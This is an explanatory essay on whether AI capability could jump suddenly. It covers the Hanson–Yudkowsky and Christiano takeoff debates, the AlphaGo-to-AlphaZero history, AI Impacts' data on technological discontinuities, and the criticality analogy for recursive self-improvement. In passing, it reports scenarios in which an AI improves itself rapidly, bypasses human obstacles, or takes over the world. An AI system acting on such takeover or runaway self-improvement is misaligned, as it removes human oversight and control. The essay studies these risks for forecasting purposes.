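# Sudden jumps in AI capability: the argument from a single discovery, and AlphaZero as a precedent

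## Background: the takeoff debate and DeepMind's game programs

Some researchers expect that a single discovery could raise AI capability far above its previous trend almost at once. They often argue that such a jump has already happened in games, citing AlphaZero, a program from the London company DeepMind that learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. Others see DeepMind's game programs as a fast but fairly ordinary stretch of progress in a narrow field, and expect AI in general to advance steadily, though perhaps very quickly.

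The dispute is part of a wider one about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. In a fast takeoff, this happens before weaker AI has time to transform the world. Writers put the maximum length of a fast takeoff at anywhere from days to about a year. Economic growth is one way to distinguish fast from slow takeoff. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who expects gradual change, predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the current doubling time at about 25 years.

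The same essay explains why speed matters. In a slow takeoff, people could test systems a little below human level and involve governments before the danger became acute. A fast takeoff would give little warning and might leave whoever built the first such system in control of what followed.

### The 2008 debate

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, debated the question at length on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky was a research fellow, later collected their posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their shorthand for an AI that improves itself extremely fast.

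Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool. It plans to improve a set of tools, use the better tools to improve them again, and keep the gains to itself until it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this could work. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could be tools of this kind. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson doubted that a few more key ideas would have saved the project, even if Engelbart had travelled forward in time to see modern software. He argued that most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users.

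Hanson expected AI to develop in the same way. He distinguished a system's architecture, meaning its most important and least modular features, from its content, the many small parts that developers can add or swap. If AI improves mainly by gaining content, and firms sell to real customers, share standards and learn from each other's work, the whole industry might grow very quickly without any single project getting far ahead. For one project to outpace the rest of the world, architecture would have to matter a great deal and large insights would have to follow one another quickly. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would increase it about a millionfold, and Hanson thought even that would be far from enough. In AI research he had seen mostly variations on a few recycled designs.

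Yudkowsky argued that AI could improve in a way humans have not. Humans have built up science and technology for thousands of years, but their brains have stayed much the same. An AI able to rewrite its own design would also improve the intelligence doing the work, so each gain would help to produce the next, a process called recursive self-improvement. In his 2008 post *Hard Takeoff*, he argued that this process should either level off quickly or accelerate sharply, and that growth at a pace comfortable for humans would require an unlikely balance between the two.

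Yudkowsky also thought that intelligence is mostly architecture, and that architecture is mostly a matter of deep insights. This view does not depend on recursive self-improvement. *Hard Takeoff* adds that human intelligence broke with the past even though humans did not rewrite their own brains. Yudkowsky took this as a slight hint that general intelligence might have a threshold, past which a system becomes far more powerful.

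AlphaZero bears most on this second view. DeepMind's programs produced better training games as they grew stronger, and those games improved their play further. But DeepMind's researchers, not the programs, redesigned the learning method. If the programs show a jump, it came from human discoveries.

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on more than the word "foom" suggests. Hanson thought history gave some reason to watch for a transition in the next century, lasting several years, to a world growth rate a hundred to a thousand times faster. Yudkowsky thought a rise in capability might take a week, but said his argument would still hold if it took two years. Hanson concluded that their main disagreement was about locality, meaning whether one project could get far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky answered that this left out a weak point, since it is much easier to argue that AIs would keep pace with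 one another than that humans would keep pace with the AIs. They also differed over warning time. Hanson pointed out that if an AI became visible one year into a two-year rise, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years would be difficult but not unheard of.

Near the end of the exchange, Yudkowsky asked himself the question that underlay the debate: "How much of the AI problem compresses to large insights", and how much is unavoidable detail? Later descriptions of the scenario still centre on a large insight. In *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, Muehlhauser (2016) quotes a description that Hanson wrote as a critic, in which a small team with resources that are tiny on a global scale finds a big innovation in AI architecture and applies it to its system. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes recalls that in the typical version,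 a small team's system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or perhaps months, with very little computing power.

Christiano later took over from Hanson in arguing for a gradual takeoff, although he still put the chance of a fast one at about one in three. In his debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano cited chess programs, which had improved smoothly for decades, while Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo, the first of DeepMind's Go programs. Yudkowsky and Hanson had already resumed their own debate in 2017 in response to AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero.

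### From amateur Go programs to AlphaZero

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 361 points, and try to surround territory and capture each other's stones. The methods that let computers beat the best human chess players worked badly in Go. A chess program looks ahead through possible moves, a procedure called tree search, and scores the positions it reaches, partly by counting pieces. Go has far more possible moves at each turn than chess, and nobody had found a simple count for judging who is ahead.

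The first Go program dates from 1968. By 1987 programs probably played better than human beginners, though *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace 2020) relies on informed guesses for those years. Progress stayed slow, and at the 1994 World Computer Go Championship the winning program lost all three of its games against young players despite a 15-stone head start.

Go programs improved faster after 2006, when the French researcher Rémi Coulom introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which originally judged a position by playing many quick random games from it to the end. In 2011 the program Zen reached the rank of amateur 5 dan on an online server, above the great majority of hobby players. With a four-stone head start, Zen beat a professional in 2012 and its rival Crazy Stone beat one in 2013. No program had yet beaten a professional on even terms on the full-sized board.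 Experts thought a win over an elite player was at least another ten years away, as DeepMind's David Silver and Demis Hassabis recalled when they announced AlphaGo (Silver and Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo*). AlphaGo had already won its first match against a professional before the announcement.

| Date | Program | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5–9 October 2015 | AlphaGo | Beats Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 behind closed doors |
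| 27 January 2016 | AlphaGo | DeepMind announces the result and publishes the method in *Nature* |
| 9–15 March 2016 | AlphaGo | Beats Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles, 4–1 in Seoul |
| 29 December 2016 – 4 January 2017 | AlphaGo Master | Wins 60 online games in a row against professionals |
| 23–27 May 2017 | AlphaGo Master | Beats Ke Jie, the world number one, 3–0 |
| 18 October 2017 | AlphaGo Zero | DeepMind reports a 100–0 win over the version that beat Lee Sedol |
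| December 2017 | AlphaZero | A preprint reports wins over leading programs in chess, shogi and Go |
| December 2018 | AlphaZero | The full evaluation appears in *Science* |

### Three systems with similar names

Arguments about the jump often run these programs together, although they differ in what they learned from and in what they could play.

DeepMind began AlphaGo's training with 30 million moves from games between human experts. A neural network learned to predict the human move 57 per cent of the time, up from a previous record of 44 per cent. The program then improved by playing against itself and learning from the results, a method called self-play. It used one network to suggest moves and another to estimate the winner. AlphaGo Master, the later and much stronger version that beat Ke Jie, had also begun with human games. So every program in the table that beat a human champion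 had started from human play.

AlphaGo Zero played only Go, and it learned from self-play alone, starting with random moves. Its only input was the stones on the board, whereas earlier versions had also received some hand-engineered features. It used one network instead of two, and it dropped the quick random games that other Go programs used to judge a position. Silver and Hassabis (2017) report in *AlphaGo Zero* that after three days of training it won all 100 games against the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and that after 40 days it was stronger than Master. Both results come from matches between DeepMind's own programs.

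*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which extended the method to chess and shogi and removed features specific to Go. AlphaGo Zero had used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board does not change the meaning of a position, which is untrue of chess because pawns move only forward. It had also assumed that every game ends in a win or a loss, while AlphaZero allows for draws. DeepMind had tuned AlphaGo Zero's search settings for Go, but used nearly the same settings for all three games in AlphaZero.

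The name AlphaZero refers to both a learning procedure and the three players DeepMind trained with it, each from scratch on a single game. In Go, AlphaZero improved only slightly on AlphaGo Zero. In the preprint, it won 60 of 100 games against the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, not the stronger one trained for 40 days. Any jump in Go would therefore have come mainly from the earlier programs. AlphaZero's contribution was to show that the method also worked in other games.

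### How Elo ratings measure strength

Comparisons between these programs mostly use Elo, a rating scale on which the difference between two players predicts the expected score between them. A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If a player's rating is d points higher than the opponent's, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a player with a 200-point lead, the exponent is −200/400 = −0.5. Since 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, the expected score is 1/1.316, or about 76 per cent. The expected score is 50 per cent for equal players, about 91 per cent for a lead of 400 points and about 99 per cent for a lead of 800. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave the predictions unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between ratings.

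The formula also works in reverse, converting a match result into a rating gap. AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which corresponds to a lead of about 363 points. A result of 100–0 shows that the gap is large but gives no finite figure, so researchers need opponents of intermediate strength to measure it.

Draws complicate comparisons between games. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports that AlphaZero won 155, drew 839 and lost six of 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, a leading chess program. Its score was therefore about 57 per cent, a lead of only about 50 Elo points. According to the 2017 preprint, frequent draws at the top level compress the Elo scale in chess compared with Go and shogi, so a given number of points in chess may represent a larger difference in skill.

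Similar reasoning helps date when programs overtook people at Go. AlphaGo Master won all three of its games against Ke Jie, which is too few to prove that it was the better player. But AlphaGo Zero scored 89 per cent against Master, so Grace reasons that Zero would be stronger than Ke Jie as long as Master could expect to win more than 11 per cent of its games against him. Given Master's three wins, Grace puts the arrival of superhuman Go in 2017, about 30 years after programs passed the level of a human beginner.

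## What counts as a discontinuity, and how rare they are

To judge whether a program broke with the past, one needs not only its Elo rating but also an estimate of how strong programs would have been by then on the earlier trend. AI Impacts, a research project that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, built its definition on this comparison. In AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence), a discontinuity, or jump, occurs when one technological advance pushes a measure of progress well above what past progress would have led people to expect. Its size is the number of years the old trend would have needed to get there:

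years ahead = (new value − value predicted by the trend) / past yearly progress

Suppose the best pump on the market moved 100 litres a minute in 1980, 200 in 1990 and 400 in 2000, and a new design moves 1,600 in 2001. A straight line from 1980 to 2000 rises by 15 litres a minute each year and predicts 415 for 2001. The new pump is (1,600 − 415) / 15 = 79 years ahead of that trend. Other trends fitted to the same data give quite different answers.

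| Assumed trend | Past yearly progress | Predicted for 2001 | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, 1980–2000 | 15 litres a minute | 415 | 79 |
| Straight line, 1990–2000 | 20 litres a minute | 420 | 59 |
| Exponential, 1980–2000 | 7.2 per cent | 429 | 19 |

For the exponential, the formula applies to the logarithm of the values. Going from 400 to 1,600 takes two doublings, which is 20 years of progress at one doubling a decade, and one of those years has passed. The exponential is the best choice here because it fits all three earlier pumps exactly, though the choice is seldom this easy with real records.

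The SS Great Eastern, a nineteenth-century steamship, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) estimates that it was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes were growing linearly or exponentially. But the sizes of the warships she used for comparison had followed a curve closer to a hyperbola, which steepens until it becomes vertical at a definite date. Compared with that curve, the Great Eastern was only 11 or 13 years ahead.

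The choice of measure matters as much as the choice of curve. If the new pump costs four times as much as the old one, litres per dollar have not risen. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, sent 98 words in 16 hours, when the fastest ships took over a week. This was an enormous jump for a message of 140 characters, but Grace notes that a ship would still have been faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words.

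Measuring progress in different units need not change the size of a discontinuity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, and therefore exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. A new program is the same number of years ahead of the trend on both scales, provided that the trend is fitted as a straight line in Elo and as an exponential in the odds. Fitting a straight line to the odds would give a misleading number of years.

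AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets conventions to limit this freedom. The researchers treat a trend as linear or exponential unless the data clearly show something else, and they accept a new, faster trend only after two unusually fast steps in a row. They measure each advance over the previous record in years of progress at the old trend's rate, then subtract the years since that record, so a century's progress made all at once after a century of standstill does not count as a jump. They record jumps of at least ten years and call those of at least 100 years large. They call a jump robust if they judge, case by case, that the old trend was clear enough to make the new point a real surprise.

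### Four things that resemble a jump

Fast progress can be smooth. A measure that is already quadrupling every year will grow about a millionfold in a decade if it stays on trend. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to speed up research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. That could happen without a jump if each month brought only slightly more progress than the last. Smooth progress can still be dangerous. Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, thinks a small group or an AI could take over the world without a step change in anything, although she considers it less likely.

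A change of slope is a lasting rise in the rate of progress. The land speed record had been climbing by about 1.8 miles per hour each year, and around the arrival of jet-propelled cars the rate rose to 164 miles per hour each year, but no record was more than ten years ahead of a straight line through the whole history. Slope changes and jumps often occur together. In 1987 a ceramic called YBa2Cu3O7 set a new record for the highest temperature at which any known material conducts electricity without resistance. That record was 140 years ahead of trend, and afterward the record rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. Grace counted 15 trends with a sharp change of slope, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. If the pattern is real, one jump is a reason to expect more fast progress, but Grace describes the pattern as a quick observation that needs checking.

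Smooth progress may also produce a jump when it crosses a threshold of usefulness. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 flew at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed that the fastest ocean liners reached in 1909. If it had had the range to cross the Atlantic, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a discontinuity. Instead, aircraft got faster and flew further for 16 years without affecting the Atlantic speed record, because they could not yet make the crossing. In 1919 a modified bomber made the first non-stop crossing at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. The record jumped by the equivalent of more than three centuries of progress at its earlier rate, but people tracking the speed and range of aircraft could have predicted this.

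The last case is a new kind of thing. The number of Xootr scooters (a brand of kick scooter) went from zero to one on the first day of production. Past yearly progress was zero, and the formula divides by it, so the first scooter was infinitely far ahead of trend. AI Impacts leaves such cases out, since every measure that starts at zero has one. One objection is that the first AGI could start high, with a powerful ability that no earlier machine had. AI Impacts answers that if the ability mattered, it would also show up in some broader measure with a longer history, such as how well people can turn resources into profit. The first aeroplane was about 40 feet wide, so flying machines started high on width, but their width was not important to most people.

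### Why Christiano's test measures speed

Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year. In a 2021 discussion of the test with Yudkowsky, Christiano put current growth at 3 to 4 per cent.

Some smooth curves fail this test, which requires output to double over four years before it first doubles within one. A hyperbola passes. Its output is inversely proportional to the time left before the curve turns vertical, so output doubles between eight and four years before that date, and first doubles within a single year between two years and one year before it. But suppose growth starts at 3 per cent a year and the growth rate doubles every three months. This curve has no discontinuity, yet it is a fast takeoff, because within about eighteen months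 output has doubled in a single year with no four-year doubling before it.

Conversely, a laboratory might make a huge jump on some measure of AI capability while regulation and slow adoption keep it out of the economic statistics for years. Yudkowsky expects world output to stay near its trend until an AI powerful enough to bypass those obstacles ends the world as we know it. He therefore expects no four-year doubling of output before then, but the growth figures would give little sign of how AI had been progressing.

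### Feedback and criticality

Feedback can make a gradual change produce an abrupt effect. Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The University of Idaho's *Neutron multiplication factor* defines k as the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the previous generation.

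If k is below 1, a single starting neutron leads on average to k neutrons in the next generation, k² in the one after, and so on. The total is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)

This comes to 100 neutrons at k = 0.99 and 1,000 at k = 0.999, so raising k by less than one per cent increases the output tenfold. At k = 1 the sum has no limit, and above 1 each generation is larger than the last until something outside the formula stops the reaction. A steady supply of neutrons behaves the same way. In a worked example from the US Department of Energy, *Effect Of Reactivity Changes On Subcritical Multiplication* (1993), a source of 1,000 neutrons a second produces a level of 2,500 at k = 0.6 and 71,400 at k = 0.986.

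Fermi's team brought the pile to its critical point by pulling out a control rod in small steps. The radiation rose and levelled off after each step until the last, a pull of 12 inches, after which it kept rising. k was then 1.0006, and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes for the 28 minutes that Fermi let the pile run, growing by a factor of about 16,000. At k = 0.9994, each starting neutron would have led to about 1,700 in all, and the reaction would have died away.

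Fermi had calculated in advance that the pile would become critical between its 56th and 57th layers. The total number of neutrons rises sharply near the critical point, but 1 divided by that total is 1 − k, which falls smoothly to zero. An observer who knew to plot 1 − k could have extrapolated it to the critical point.

In the analogy to recursive self-improvement, k is the average number of further improvements of the same size that each improvement leads to. The process dies out if k is below one and keeps growing if k is above one. Christiano argues that AI which is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI which is great at it. Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that there is a vast difference between a k of 0.999 and a k of 1.001, so the mediocre AI might come only a month or an hour earlier.

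He himself had called the comparison inexact in 2008. Every fission is alike, whereas a program cannot apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice and must keep finding new improvements. Neutrons multiplying in a pile also do not add uranium to it, so k stays roughly where the engineers set it, but an AI that improves itself may change its own multiplier, upwards if it becomes a better researcher or downwards if the remaining improvements are harder to find.

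AI Impacts argues that recursive self-improvement is not strictly a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little faster than the one before. If growth became fast enough soon enough, it might look like a discontinuity to people living through it. AI Impacts doubts that this would happen, since positive feedback loops are common and very rarely run fast and far enough to dominate everything else.

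*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* sets out the mathematics. Economists often model the process with the equation

rate of improvement = c × A^r

where A is the AI's capability and c is a constant. If r = 1, growth is exponential. If r is less than 1, it is slower than that, and if r is greater than 1 the curve turns vertical at a finite date. Even then it has no break before that date.

The equation treats improvement as continuous, but AI systems improve in rounds. Redesigning the software around a model might take seconds, training a better model takes months, and developing a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many can fit before any given date, and the curve never becomes vertical. According to the paper, progress would plausibly accelerate from a human-speed exponential to a much steeper one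 at machine speed, and eventually level off. That would be a change of slope, possibly a drastic one. People outside the laboratories might still see jumps, because they see only the models that companies release, and faster research would widen the capability gap between releases.

### The historical record

AI Impacts looked for jumps in the history of technology in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, extended until 2020). It gathered about ninety suggestions from acquaintances, online appeals and image searches for abrupt graphs. It also offered prizes, which Discover magazine put at between $50 and $500. It kept the cases for which it could find usable data, which left 38 trends in 21 areas, from the height of buildings to deaths from syphilis.

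In these trends they found 88 jumps of at least ten years, including 39 of at least 100 years. Many were in trends so patchy that almost any new point might have looked surprising. Only 14 were both large and robust, and these came from ten events.

| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
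| SS Great Eastern | Size of ships | About 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | Length of bridge spans | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per kilogram of explosive | About 7,000 |
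| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Superconducting temperature | 140 |

Several famous inventions are missing from the list of discontinuities. Penicillin did not cause a sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling. Eli Whitney's cotton gin was perhaps 10 to 25 years ahead of the previous trend in cotton cleaned per worker, but the data are poor. Neither of the two AI trends, the ratings of chess programs and the error rates of image-recognition systems, contained a jump equal to ten years of progress at the previous rate.

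Some of the events in the table brought little improvement on any broader measure. The Great Eastern never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years, and nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris from 75 miles away, fired 25 miles into the air when the previous known record was about one mile. It carried a small payload, needed frequent new barrels and was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone wanted one.

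### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the largest jump in the table and the one that writers on AI cite most often. Over roughly a thousand years, explosives had improved from about half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice its power. In 1945 the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. At the earlier rate of a fourfold gain per thousand years, that further 2,250-fold gain would have taken about 5,600 years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more exact data and gives about 7,000 years. Fitting a straight line, or leaving out early gunpowder, still gives more than 3,000 years.

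There is no clear sign, however, that the first nuclear weapons were cheaper than earlier explosives for the same energy, let alone thousands of years ahead on cost. In 2014 dollars, an early plutonium bomb cost about $335 million to make and released as much energy as 20,000 tons of TNT, or roughly $16,800 for each ton. TNT had cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920, and ammonium nitrate, the other main ingredient of many wartime bombs, cost about $5,600 for the same energy. Including development costs, the nine bombs that the United States had built by 1946 cost about $111,000 per ton of TNT equivalent. The comparison is rough and somewhat unfair to nuclear weapons, because the older prices cover only the explosive material, not a finished bomb. AI Impacts also had too few early prices to establish a trend. Later nuclear weapons were much cheaper, at perhaps $400 a ton for those that the United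 States was planning in 2013.

Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, argues that the leap in the power of the best available explosive came from switching from chemical to nuclear energy, with nothing in between. Grace distinguishes this leap from the sudden change in a single pile as it becomes critical. The two are easy to confuse because a bomb needs a critical mass and a small one will not work. Scientists discovered fission only in 1938, less than seven years before the first nuclear explosion. Even if feeble nuclear bombs had been possible and had improved gradually over those years, explosives would still have made about a thousand years of progress every year.

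AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* observes that the United States tried to build the bomb almost as soon as it realised that it could. The weapon was already worth an enormous investment when scientists found out that it was possible, so there had been no earlier period in which to build weaker versions. A similar jump in AI would need a similarly rich, undiscovered source of capability. The argument from criticality is a separate one about how fast an AI might improve once the right parts are in place, and the 7,000-year figure doesn't support it.

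### What the base rate is worth

About a third of the trends (12 of 38) contained at least one large, robust jump. AI Impacts describes this result as a loose upper bound. It isn't an estimate for technology in general, because the researchers chose trends they suspected had jumps. Grace listed what a more random sample would show among the open questions.

Other errors could make the count of jumps too high or too low. If historians have lost the record of intermediate inventions, gradual progress will look like a jump. This is probably why two obscure cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, each appear to be more than a thousand years ahead of the trend. The researchers also followed some trends for only short periods and may have missed jumps outside those periods. Partly because her team kept finding large jumps where it had not been looking, Grace ended the project thinking they were more common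 than she had believed, though still not common.

The average trend had one large, robust jump per thousand years. Such jumps made up 1.4 per cent of new data points but 14 per cent of all progress. At one jump per thousand years, any one measure of AI would have about a 1 per cent chance of a large jump in a decade, and someone following fifty unrelated measures should expect one about every twenty years. A large jump on one of many AI measures is therefore much less surprising than a jump on a measure chosen in advance.

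Counting in years also makes leaps look bigger in slow fields. Explosives had improved so slowly before 1945 that doubling the previous best would have counted as a leap of about 500 years. In a field whose main measure doubled every year, the 2,250-fold leap of the first nuclear weapons would amount to only about 11 years of progress. A hundred-year jump is therefore a very demanding standard for a fast-moving field like AI, where a jump of a few years could be dramatic.

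The number of jumps depended more on the kind of measure than on anything else in the data. Sixteen of the trends tracked features of a product that were desirable but not its main purpose, such as the size of a ship, and these contained 73 of the 88 jumps. Another six tracked how well a product did its main job, and these contained only two jumps, each equal to less than a hundred years of progress. Six trends are very few, but the contrast fits the idea that progress is smoother where many people are working directly on the thing being measured.

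## The argument that one discovery could produce a jump

Large jumps are rare in the history of technology, so anyone who expects one in AI needs a reason to think that intelligence is unusual. The usual reason is a missing insight: a single idea without which general intelligence stays out of reach and with which it comes quickly. People in the debate also call it the "secret sauce". Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

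1. General intelligence rests on one or a few simple insights, and at least one of them is still missing.
2. AI systems without the last insight are far weaker than systems with it, so that insight brings most of the gain.
3. When someone finds it, the computing power needed to exploit it already exists.
4. The finder can exploit it before others copy it.

If premises 1 to 3 hold, the best AI that anyone can build will jump in capability. Premise 4 determines whether one project jumps alone or the whole industry jumps together. The premises are not independent, since a project that gained enormously from the discovery could do more with a short head start, so multiplying four separate probabilities could make the scenario look less likely than it is.

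### The case for a simple missing insight

AI Impacts calls this the "one algorithm" argument. If a technology is conceptually simple, people may discover it in very few steps, and if it is also valuable, each step may bring a great deal of progress. AI Impacts gives three reasons for suspecting that intelligence is simple. First, intelligence evolved fairly quickly. Second, the mental moves needed to play Go may cover a large class of intellectual work, once a system can also find its way among many different situations. Third, deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, underlies nearly all current AI and may already be the algorithm, needing only more hardware and some adjustment.

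The case for a jump would be weaker if researchers already have the algorithm, because the remaining work would mostly be acquiring enough hardware, which usually happens gradually. A new insight could produce a jump only if today's large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are still missing something.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expects at least one more big idea. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes him as betting on a new architecture "as big of a gain as transformers [were] to LSTMs". The transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, dates from 2017 and replaced long short-term memory networks (LSTMs). Marcus had argued in 2022 that making language models larger would not lead to general intelligence.

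If an idea is missing, it could still arrive soon. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which a state of affairs that has lasted a years has an even chance of lasting another a. In general,

chance of the next discovery within t years = t / (t + a)

The transformer was nine years old when the essay appeared in 2026, so the rule gives a 25 per cent chance of an equally important idea within three years and a 50 per cent chance within nine. For an idea as important as deep learning, which the essay dates to 2010, the rule gives a 25 per cent chance within about five years. The rule is crude, and it doesn't estimate how large the gain would be. The essay also predicts that the first AGI will still use neural networks, and probably deep learning too, so the new idea would be added to many old ones.

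AI Impacts finds the one-algorithm argument weak because people have invented many simple things, but jumps have been rare. To change its mind, it would want a strong reason to think intelligence is unusually simple for an invention, and evidence that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps that its search missed.

### Chimpanzees and humans

Supporters of the argument draw their strongest evidence from biology. Humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago, a short time for evolution, and their brains are much alike. In his 2021 debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky argued that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the brain technology of humans but less than 10 per cent of the impact on their surroundings.

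Yudkowsky reads human evolution as a case in which a small change in design produced a very wide range of abilities. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time. It shaped human brains for tasks such as chipping flint handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting other humans. The same brains could later do chemistry, metallurgy and nuclear physics, which had played no part in their evolution. He concludes that a small change to a mind's design can produce an enormous gain in ability, and that AI researchers might make a similar change.

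Christiano replied that evolution selects for fitness, meaning success in surviving and reproducing, rather than for usefulness, and that fitness may well have improved continuously. Traits that are not under selection can change very quickly once they happen to matter. Humans are better than chimpanzees at the tasks chimpanzees evolved to do, but by a much smaller margin than at building power stations. The Astral Codex Ten essay on the debate compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products for years without a sales department. When it opens one, sales rise from almost nothing to millions, though the products have improved no faster than before. AI developers want useful systems from the start, so Christiano expects the usefulness of AI to grow more steadily.

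He added that the prior probability of this explanation limits how much the comparison should change anyone's view. Let J be the hypothesis that intelligence naturally comes in jumps, and let p be the probability that humans would have succeeded suddenly even if J were false, because evolution had been selecting for something else. The sudden human success has a probability of p without J and at most 1 with it, so observing it can multiply the odds of J by no more than 1/p. If p is one half, odds of 1 to 9 rise to at most 2 to 9, which raises the probability of J from 10 per cent to at most about 18 per cent.

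Yudkowsky accepts that progress towards generality may look somewhat different when engineers aim for it. But he thinks the most important fact is one Christiano's explanation leaves out, that a few genetic changes opened up many fields at once. Evolution's indifference to usefulness may explain only why apes stayed narrow for so long. Yudkowsky argues that a small change with a large effect must have existed, and that it will still exist when engineers are searching. In his view, Christiano assumes that progress is smooth by default, finds a reason to set aside the one known case of general intelligence, and returns to his assumption.

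Yudkowsky allows for another route, in which large neural networks gradually become useful in many fields. Training them produces shallower knowledge than an animal has, but from far more data. He argues that the deeper kind of generality would still be left to find, and that researchers might find it before the shallow kind had transformed the economy.

The disagreement is about whether useful systems could exist between the abilities of a chimpanzee and a human. AI Impacts reasons that if Christiano is right, engineers aiming for human-like success could build a system with a chimpanzee-sized brain that was human-like but somewhat less capable. Companies would sell that system first and a better one later. If generality does not come in degrees, companies would have little to sell until someone has the insight. The history of apes cannot settle this, because evolution was not selecting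 for the intermediate system.

### The rival explanation from culture

Humans may also owe their success to groups more than to individual brains. With language, people can share discoveries and add to them over generations, and AI Impacts thinks it is unclear how much of the human advantage would remain without this. In tests of spatial understanding, calculation and causality, toddlers and chimpanzees do about equally well, with orangutans a little behind. Toddlers do far better only in learning from others. Adults would presumably do better on all the tests, but they have spent years learning from other people.

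If culture is the main explanation for the human jump, AI may have little to gain from repeating it. Language let humans pass on much more knowledge than genes can carry. AI developers have never faced that limit, because they can copy everything a system has learned. They also train language models on a large part of what humans have written.

The cultural explanation does not rule out a missing insight, because whatever made the human brain so much better at accumulating culture may itself have been a simple change. A participant in the discussion of *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a post that examines Christiano's reply, takes the point of the comparison to be that if a simple change did so much for chimpanzees, simple changes might do as much for neural networks. The usual answer is that AI researchers, unlike evolution, are constantly looking for such changes and are unlikely to miss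 an easy one for long. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* calls its own arguments speculative and reports only a small shift in its author's views towards a very fast takeoff.

### Whether the last insight brings most of the gain

Finding a simple missing insight would produce a jump only if systems without it were much worse. Yudkowsky thinks people are too quick to assume that such systems would be nearly as good. A system with 19 of 20 critical insights need not have 95 per cent of the intelligence of one with all 20. He cites AlphaGo, which in his view added only a little to existing AI technology and still broke the trend in Go.

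AI Impacts also considers three reasons AGI might be powerful in its first working version. First, AGI would belong to an unusually new class of technology. Second, a mature AGI would be far beyond anything people have now, so even a minimal one might be powerful. Third, AGI might not work at all in a low-quality form, much as half a word processor is no use to a writer. AI Impacts answers that if an ideal AGI would be much smarter than humans, then humans are themselves a lesser but functional form of general intelligence. Humans also did not go straight from their current level to a far higher one, although this may be because their brains could not easily get more hardware. AI Impacts knows of no general tendency for technologies that become very important to begin with larger jumps, but it has not specifically searched for one.

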